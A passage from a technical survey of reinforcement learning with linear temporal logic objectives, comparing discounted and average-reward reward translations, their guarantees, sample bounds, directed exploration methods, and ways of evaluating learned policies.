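| FlatWorld, continuous moves | Alternate between yellow and red, and avoid blue | PPO | 50 | not listed |
| Carlo, a driving simulator | Drive round a circular track forever without crashing | PPO | 500 | not listed |

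LCER clearly sped up learning in every environment except Carlo, where the agent learned about as well without it. The final policies appeared to carry out their tasks, but the paper reports learning curves, not satisfaction probabilities. It calls measuring those probabilities in continuous environments an open problem.

The experiments hardly test the weakness of eventual discounting. Only Pacman has random transitions, so in the other environments no loop can break by chance once the policy stops exploring. At γ = 0.95, a loop that broke once in 1,000 rounds would still score 0.98. Short training runs can also bring back the bias against slow routes. If each run ends after 50 steps, an agent that takes a 100-step route never receives the reward, even if that route scores well under the objective.

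### Why no discounted reward works for every environment

All the surrogate rewards so far need parameters that suit the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues (2021) asked whether a translation could work without knowledge of these probabilities. They call a translation optimality-preserving if it computes a reward from the states, actions, labels and formula alone, and every policy that maximises this reward also maximises the satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are. They proved that no such translation into discounted reward exists for reachability or safety, even if a reward machine supplies the reward.

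The lift example can show why. Suppose the task is to reach the office. Button a₁ works with probability p at each press and always leads to the office. Button a₂ always works on the first press, but leads to the office with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the basement. For every p above zero, the best policy is to press a₁ until it works, which succeeds with probability 1. At p = 0, a₁ never works, so the robot should press a₂.

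The translation has no access to p, so it must produce the same reward machine in all these cases. For every positive p, always pressing a₁ must earn at least as much as pressing a₂. Discounted rewards change only slightly when p changes slightly, so the same must be true at p = 0. An agent that presses a dead button forever therefore maximises the reward but never reaches the office, which contradicts the requirement.

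This argument does not apply to average reward, because average reward can be discontinuous in p. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step in the office, then always choosing a₁ gives an average reward of 1 for every positive p and 0 at p = 0, which matches its satisfaction probability.

### An average reward with the right memory

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that an optimality-preserving translation into average reward exists for all of LTL, but the reward must have memory. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current step, a car that visits once and then drives around elsewhere forever has the same long-run average as a car that drives around elsewhere from the start. Such a reward cannot distinguish the two, even if the designer knows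 every transition probability.

Adding the automaton's state as memory is necessary but not sufficient. If every step inside an accepting end component gave a reward of 1, the office robot could stand still in the office and collect the maximum. If only accepting states gave rewards, frequent visits would earn more than rare ones, which can favour a risky policy. Le and colleagues therefore fix one way of satisfying the formula. They use the graph of the product to select small accepting components in which each state has exactly one allowed action. An agent that follows these actions forever visits every state of the component infinitely often, and so satisfies the formula. The reward machine gives 1 at every step inside a selected component, but if the agent takes any other action there, all later rewards are 0.

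For the office robot, a selected component might be one particular circuit through both rooms. Every step of the circuit gives a reward of 1, so a long circuit has the same average reward as a short one. A robot that satisfies the formula by a different circuit may receive no reward, but the maximum average reward still equals the maximum satisfaction probability. This is because no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first one's satisfaction probability. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best therefore has a satisfaction probability within ε of V_max, and this holds without choosing a discount factor or assuming a gap.

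This version needs the transition graph, though not the probabilities. To remove that requirement, Le and colleagues have the reward machine record every transition observed so far and select components from this partial graph. The machine may at first reward a circuit that has an unseen exit. But if the agent keeps following the circuit, the exit will eventually occur with probability 1, and the machine then updates its graph and selects again. Mistaken rewards therefore last only a finite time, so they don't affect the long-run average.

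If the graph is given, the reward machine is about as large as the automaton. Otherwise, it needs a separate state to record each set of transitions that the agent might have seen. Three environment states, two actions and a two-state automaton give 36 conceivable transitions, and so about 69 billion sets. The machine also reads the environment's states and actions, not just their labels, so a designer cannot build it once from the formula and reuse it in other environments.

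### Raising the discount factor in stages

A translation is useful only if some algorithm can maximise the resulting reward. Most convergence proofs for average reward assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and the product with such a reward machine breaks this assumption, because a forfeited reward may be lost for good. Le and colleagues give an algorithm that converges without it. At stage k it runs an existing PAC algorithm for discounted reward with three settings:

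- The discount factor is 1 − 1/k.
- The permitted error is 1/k.
- The permitted probability of failure is 1/k².

Suppose a policy's average reward is lower than the best by g. At stage k, this lowers its discounted reward by about gk, because a discount factor of 1 − 1/k gives substantial weight to about k steps. Higher rewards in the early steps can offset some of this loss, but the offset stays bounded as k grows. Eventually the loss exceeds the offset and the permitted error combined, so a successful stage can no longer return this policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every policy returned after some finite stage has optimal average reward.

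With the certain 100-step route and the 0.9 gamble, the algorithm returns the gamble in early stages and switches to the certain route at stage 941, when the discount factor passes 0.9989. If the route took 1,000 steps, the switch would happen at about stage 9,500. The threshold is the same as for a fixed discount factor, but the user no longer has to guess it, because the algorithm's discount factor eventually passes every threshold below 1. This settled the open problem of Alur and colleagues about learning LTL in the limit.

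Palasamudram and colleagues object that Le and colleagues did not implement their algorithm, and that an analysis in terms of discount factors gives no insight into when optimal policies appear. They also understate the result by describing it as convergence in value only, since the theorem guarantees a finite stage after which all policies are optimal. Their own result for reachability differs in linking that stage to properties of the environment.

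### Learning in one uninterrupted run

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use a much smaller reward machine but make stronger assumptions. Their agent learns in a single run without resets, as a plant controller might have to. The work extends a 2022 conference paper and appeared in a journal in March 2026.

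The first assumption is that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The second is that the formula is an absolute liveness property, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does so after any finite sequence of events is added at the front. GF a, FG a and the office robot's task qualify. G ¬stairwell does not, because adding a visit to the stairwell at the front violates it. A designer can make any formula φ qualify by replacing it with F φ, but F G ¬stairwell only requires that the robot eventually stops entering the stairwell.

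Under these assumptions the highest satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, because the agent can always return and try again. The assumptions rule out both of this section's examples, the choice between a certain route and a gamble and the loop that eventually breaks, because each involves a permanent failure. The method therefore does not resolve the hard trade-offs that those examples illustrate.

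The automaton can still trap the agent even if the environment does not. For (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), the automaton has to commit to one of the two options, and the agent cannot go back if the choice is wrong. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state. This is legitimate because events before the last reset cannot affect an absolute liveness property. Accepting transitions earn a reward of 1, and each reset earns a negative reward c so that the agent does not reset forever to collect easy rewards.

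They prove that if c is low enough, every deterministic memoryless policy on this product that maximises the average reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The proof takes c below −1/f, where f is the lowest long-run frequency of resets under any such policy that keeps resetting. If f is one in 1,000, c has to be below −1,000. As with the discount factors, the threshold depends on the unknown environment. The guarantee also doesn't extend to policies with unlimited memory, which can violate the formula while their average reward approaches the maximum. With FG a, for example, an agent can stay where a holds for one step, then two, then three, and so on, leaving and resetting after each stay.

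The learner is Differential Q-learning, which estimates the average reward and judges each action by how much better or worse it does than that average. It converges if, among other conditions, the agent keeps updating every state-action pair and updates none of them far less often than the others. The result extends to weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent leaves for good under every policy, but only for formulas whose truth doesn't change when one adds a finite prefix to a run or removes one.

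The experiments used ten environments, the largest with 15,426 product states. In the first test, which allowed no resets, Kazemi and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and environment and trained for 10 million steps with each. In many environments, the rewards of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues produced no satisfying policy under any combination. The new method reached probability 1 in every environment, though not under every combination. When the older methods could reset, training times were comparable. The new method took 1 second on a small frozen lake, against 20 and 10 for the older methods, and 16 seconds on a double grid, against 3 and 3. In eight of the ten environments the reset penalty was only −1, which never meets the condition in the proof. A model checker confirmed that these policies were optimal, but this check requires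 a known model.

Kazemi and colleagues also treat a version of LTL-constrained policy optimisation in which the agent maximises an average reward among the policies that satisfy the formula. At each step, with a small probability β, the agent is called on to make an accepting transition, and it earns less at every step until it does. The rest of the time it collects the ordinary reward. For every ε, a small enough β and large enough penalties for resets yield a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability and has an average reward within ε of the best. Delay reduces the reward here, unlike under LCP, so the agent has a reason to head directly for an accepting transition. In seven small tests with β = 0.05, all learned policies satisfied their formulas with probability 1. The average reward was within 0.004 of the optimum in six tests and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

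### What a stopping rule with a known error would require

Neither eventual discounting nor these average-reward algorithms give the user a stopping point with a known error. The bound for eventual discounting contains O_max, which the user doesn't know, and assumes that the learner has already found the highest-scoring policy. The average-reward theorems apply only in the limit. A user who stops the algorithm of Le and colleagues at stage 900 will very probably get the gamble, and the output doesn't show that the better policy would have appeared 41 stages later.

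Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, show how much extra information would turn average-reward learning into a method with a known error. Their agent maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, subject to visiting a second set infinitely often with at least a required probability. For example, a robot might have to serve its customers forever with the highest possible probability while returning to its charger forever with probability at least 0.9. With a generative model, their algorithm needs

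Õ( 1/p + B/ε² )

samples for each state-action pair. Here p is a lower bound on certain non-zero transition probabilities. B is an upper bound on the transient time, the longest average time that any deterministic memoryless policy takes to reach the states to which it will keep returning. With high probability, both the objective and the constraint are then within ε of their targets, provided that some policy meets the constraint.

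The algorithm first learns the maximal end components and merges each into a single state. It then solves the remaining reachability problem as a constrained average-reward problem. The result may be a mixture of two policies, in which case the agent picks one at random at the start and keeps it for the whole run. In the example of the loop that breaks once in 10,000 rounds, B is at least 10,000, so for ε = 0.05 the second term is at least 4 million samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithms.

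Wagner and colleagues also prove that the term 1/p is unavoidable, although ordinary average-reward learning has no such term. For example, a robot must choose permanently between two rooms, and its task is to see a lamp light up infinitely often. In one room the lamp lights up with probability p at each step, and in the other it never does. The robot settles after a single step, so B is small. If p = 0.0001, the lamp's average reward differs by only about 0.0001 between the rooms, and a learner that optimises only average reward can ignore the difference. For the recurrence task, however, the satisfaction probability is 1 in one room and 0 in the other, and the learner needs on the order of 10,000 samples to tell them apart.

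## How many samples the methods need in practice

Worst-case bounds are poor predictors of how fast a method learns in a particular environment. LCP found a good Pacman policy from about 11 samples per state-action pair, far fewer than its theorem requires. Many other methods learn slowly or not at all, even when maximising their reward would produce the right policy. Shao considers existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical because they need too much data and users don't know how to set the key parameters.

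### Why a correct objective can be slow to learn

Suppose a robot has to visit three rooms in a fixed order and gets a reward only at the third. If it starts by moving at random and has a 10% chance of finding each room in turn before the episode ends, it gets its first reward after about 1,000 episodes on average. Until then it has no evidence that one action is better than another. With a reward for each room, it would start learning after about 10 episodes.

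The automaton also multiplies the number of states. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024), a grid of 2,500 squares and an automaton with seven states give 17,500 product states. With eight actions in each, Q-learning has up to 140,000 values to estimate. It must learn about each square separately in every automaton state, unless a method such as LCER relabels its experience.

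A discount factor γ close to 1 makes learning even slower. Most of the weight falls on rewards within the effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. The best known sample bound for discounted rewards grows with the cube of this horizon, so going from 0.99 to 0.9999 raises the bound by a factor of a million. But keeping γ low to save samples may change which policy is optimal.

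### Exploring towards the next automaton state

Kantaros and Wang change only how a Q-learning agent explores, not its reward. An ordinary agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise picks one at random. Their agent replaces some of the random actions with directed ones. For each automaton state, the algorithm finds the smallest number of transitions needed to reach an accepting state. It then identifies the squares that would trigger a transition closer to an accepting state, and uses the moves observed so far to compute a shortest path to one of them. The path avoids squares, such as obstacles, that would trigger any other transition. The directed action is the one most likely to move the robot along this path.

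Directing a robot's exploration can make it much more likely to reach its target. Suppose the target square is five moves away, each move offers eight actions, and the right one succeeds with probability 0.75. A robot that always takes the right action follows the path with probability 0.75⁵, or 24%, compared with roughly (1/8)⁵, or one in 33,000, for a robot that acts at random.

Kantaros and Wang prove that directed exploration makes the robot more likely to reach the next automaton state in the fewest possible steps if the transition probabilities and the share of directed actions meet a certain condition. The user can't check this condition because the probabilities are unknown, and Kantaros and Wang describe the results as mainly existential. Reaching the next automaton state quickly may also be the wrong aim. In one of their examples, a robot in a corridor can reach one exit in two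 moves that each work with probability 0.7, or another in four moves that always work, and the directed action takes it towards the nearer exit.

This doesn't affect what Q-learning eventually converges to, because the remaining random actions ensure that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, as convergence requires. The original reward's guarantee therefore still holds. In the experiments, however, that reward comes from a Rabin automaton. It gives 10 for good states and −0.1 for bad ones, with γ = 0.99, and has the same kind of weakness as the 2014 reward of Sadigh and colleagues, which the wrong policy can maximise. Kantaros and Wang also describe a version of their exploration method for LDBAs, for which rewards with stronger theorems exist.

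The experiments used grids of 100, 400 and 2,500 squares, where each move reached the intended square with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. Directed exploration produced policies with a non-zero satisfaction probability within the first few hundred episodes. Random exploration and two other standard strategies typically caught up after a few thousand episodes in products with fewer than 10,000 states, but remained far behind in larger ones. On one task on the 400-square grid, however, the least directed version did best, and random exploration slightly outperformed the two more strongly directed versions.

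The agent's model of the environment did not have to be accurate. On the two smaller grids, results hardly changed when the agent stopped updating its model after the first 30 or 100 episodes. Kantaros and Wang also ran a conventional planner with the exact transition probabilities. It was faster than Q-learning in products with fewer than 5,000 states, but it needed too much memory for products with more than 15,000. The directed method handled products with hundreds of thousands of states.

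### Rewarding progress through the automaton

*Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) adds a bonus for progress through the automaton. Its method, DRL², estimates the value of each automaton state under eventual discounting. When the automaton changes state, the agent receives a bonus equal to the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one.

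To compute these values, DRL² needs the probabilities of moving between automaton states. If it estimated them from observed frequencies alone, every value would be 0 until the agent had reached an accepting state. DRL² therefore starts by assuming that the automaton moves to each possible next state with equal probability, and corrects this assumption as data arrive.

If the office robot must also never enter the stairwell, its automaton has the states q₀ (waiting for the office), q₁ (waiting for coffee) and q₂ (round complete), plus a dead end for violations. Under the initial assumption and with γ = 0.99, their values are 0.33, 0.66, 1.33 and 0. The robot then receives a bonus of 0.33 for reaching the office and 0.65 for completing the round, and loses 1.00 when it starts the next one. If it enters the stairwell while waiting for coffee, it loses 0.66. The bonuses and the loss in a full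 round almost cancel, so the robot can't profit from collecting the bonuses repeatedly.

Bagatella and colleagues prove that the bonuses preserve the optimal policy if its runs visit accepting states infinitely often. They add up the bonuses along a run, and all terms cancel except those for the first and last automaton states. Repeated visits to accepting states discount the last term to zero. The cancellation is exact only if the formula uses the discount of the state the agent leaves, but the published formula uses that of the state it enters, which causes an error of about 1% of the reward in this example.

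If a run stops making accepting visits, the last term can remain. This does no harm in the dead end, whose value is 0, but a robot that walks to the office and stays there forever keeps its bonus. With the initial values, staying there would score higher than a policy that satisfies the formula with a probability below about 0.7% and otherwise ends in a fall down the stairs. The distortion can grow during training, because the values may rise towards 1/(1 − γ) as the robot succeeds more often. A policy that satisfies the formula with certainty remains optimal if the cancellation is exact, but the guarantee can fail where every policy carries some risk.

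In deterministic grid worlds, DRL² learned faster than LCER and plain Q-learning when the agent had to follow a long corridor or visit several zones in order. Bagatella and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm and two simulated legged robots. Those results were noisier, but DRL² was competitive on the simpler tasks and probably better on the harder ones. They report learning curves for the eventually discounted return, not satisfaction probabilities. DRL² also gives no guidance until the automaton changes state, so it doesn't help an agent that never triggers the first change.

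Another common way to speed up learning is to split a task into subtasks and learn each one separately, but this can rule out the best policy. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rooms at the end of one-way conveyor belts. The robot has to fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. Both tasks begin with the parcel, so a robot that considers only the first subtask has no basis for choosing a room. If the two tasks are equally likely, it fails half the time, however much data it has.

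### Soft labels and finer tracking

A reward for satisfying a formula also has no useful gradient. Moving a robot one centimetre closer to the office leaves the label "in the office" false, and the reward stays at 0. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) replaces each true-or-false label with a probability that changes smoothly with the robot's position or speed. The automaton is then in several states at once, each with some probability, and the reward becomes a smooth function of the robot's actions. A differentiable simulator computes how a small change in an action would change the next state, which can then be used to adjust the policy to increase the reward.

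With soft labels, the original guarantee holds only approximately. With exact labels, the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability as the discount factor goes to 1. Bozkurt and his co-authors bound the difference between the soft and exact returns, and the user can tighten this bound by adjusting the labels. This difference adds to the error of the surrogate. If the surrogate is within 0.01 of the satisfaction probability for every policy, and the soft labels add an error of at most 0.02, then a policy within 0.02 of the best soft return has a satisfaction probability within 0.08 of V_max. Sharper labels reduce the error from softening but make the reward flatter almost everywhere, which was the original problem.

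In experiments, the method achieved up to twice the return of methods with exact labels, but this doesn't mean that the robot is twice as likely to satisfy the formula. The method requires a simulator that can compute the derivatives it uses, and gradient ascent may lead to a local optimum, where small changes to the policy cannot improve it but larger ones might.

Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, propose a more detailed record of progress for LTL over finite traces. They split a formula into its parts and mark each part as true, false or open at every step. For "collect key A and key B", a robot that has found only key A has one part true and the other open. They prove that the algorithm never marks a part true or false before the trace determines its value. The algorithm needs at most on the order of 2ᴸn² operations for a trace of n steps and a formula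 nested L levels deep. For five levels and 1,000 steps, this is about 32 million operations.

Brindise and colleagues leave tests in reinforcement learning to future work, so nobody has yet shown that the method saves samples. It could make learning harder, because the full record has an entry for every part of the formula at every step and would greatly enlarge the agent's state. One of their suggested rewards is for behaviour the agent has not shown before. A new way of failing would also earn this reward, so the theorem about correct tracking doesn't guarantee that the best policy satisfies the formula.

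### Choosing the discount that trains better

Some recent methods give up the stronger theoretical guarantee to learn faster. *DeepLTL* and SemLTL (from Abate and colleagues) each train one neural network to follow many formulas, including formulas not seen in training. Both use ordinary discounting at every step. Abate and colleagues report that this gives a better training signal than eventual discounting, which agrees with the earlier work on DeepLTL.

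A likely reason is that eventual discounting gives the same value to a robot that reaches its goal in 20 steps and one that takes 200. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99, each step closer to the goal raises the value by about 1%, which gives the agent a reason to keep moving towards it. But ordinary discounting also biases the agent towards fast gambles. Abate and colleagues add a reward of −1 when the automaton enters a dead end, but this doesn't remove the bias. In the earlier choice between a certain 100-step route and a 0.9 gamble, the gamble has a value of 0.79 at γ = 0.99 even with the penalty, against 0.37 for the certain route. The penalty would have to exceed about 5 to change the choice, and would have to be larger still if the certain route were longer.

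Abate and colleagues compared both methods with LTL2Action, which tracks the part of a formula not yet satisfied but can't handle recurrence or stability. In LetterWorld, the agent visits letters on a 7-by-7 grid. In their version of ZoneEnv, a simulated robot moves between coloured zones. The table shows success rates for some of the finite tasks, over five training seeds with 500 episodes each.

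| Environment and task | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small tasks | 9 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| LetterWorld, changing letters to avoid | 233 | 0.57 | timed out | 0.99 |
| LetterWorld, one letter to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 0.12 | timed out | 0.91 |
| ZoneEnv, small tasks | 9 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| ZoneEnv, changing zones to avoid | 83 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

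DeepLTL timed out when it couldn't choose a single action within 600 seconds. It lists the paths through the automaton before acting, and their number can grow faster than exponentially. An automaton with nine states can have almost a million paths. SemLTL instead describes each automaton state by the formulas that remain to be satisfied, and constructs states only when the agent reaches them. On the task with 1,072 automaton states, it constructed about seven per episode, which reduces computation but not the number of training samples.

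The high success rates show that ordinary discounting can work well, but these environments hardly test its tendency to favour fast but risky routes. Their randomness comes mainly from the placement of the letters, the zones and the agent, so a fast route is probably seldom risky. SemLTL's success rate of 0.79 on its hardest ZoneEnv tasks also doesn't show why the other runs failed. The agent may have preferred a risky route, or the network may not have learned the task.

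### Measuring whether a policy satisfies its formula

For a small environment with known probabilities, a model checker such as PRISM can compute the satisfaction probability of a learned policy. Fixing the policy turns the product MDP into a Markov chain, and the model checker solves a system of linear equations for the probability that an infinite run visits accepting states infinitely often.

Kantaros and Wang use a similar calculation to evaluate their policies during training, averaging over all starting squares. They can do this because they know the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't. The calculation is impractical for the robot in ZoneEnv, whose distance sensor alone returns 160 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just two intervals would give more than 10⁴⁸ cells. Researchers therefore test deep policies on a finite number of finite runs, called rollouts.

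A finite rollout can show that an agent has reached its goal, but not whether the agent will satisfy a formula such as GF a or FG a. For such tasks, Abate and colleagues count visits to accepting states. On ZoneEnv tasks whose final requirement was to stay in one zone forever, SemLTL averaged 2,503 visits and DeepLTL 914. SemLTL stayed longer on average, but a run that eventually leaves the zone violates the formula, however long it stayed.

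Rollouts are more informative about violations of a safety rule. If a policy violates its rule in a fraction p of rollouts, the probability that 300 independent rollouts contain no violation is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 0.01, this is 4.9%, so a tester who sees no violation in 300 rollouts can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts without a violation. These figures hold only for the conditions tested and for violations within the length of a rollout. If each rollout lasts 1,000 steps and the risk per step is constant, a 1% chance of violation per rollout becomes a 63% chance over 100,000 steps.

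Such a test can be misleading, as with the loop that breaks with probability 0.0001 per round. If a tester watches 300 rollouts of 50 rounds each, the probability of seeing no break in the 15,000 rounds is 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%, even though a model checker would report a satisfaction probability of 0. More rollouts of the same length would probably reveal a break, but they could never show that a loop that cannot break will keep going forever. To show that, the tester would need to know how long a run takes to settle, as with the ε-recurrence time of Perez and colleagues.
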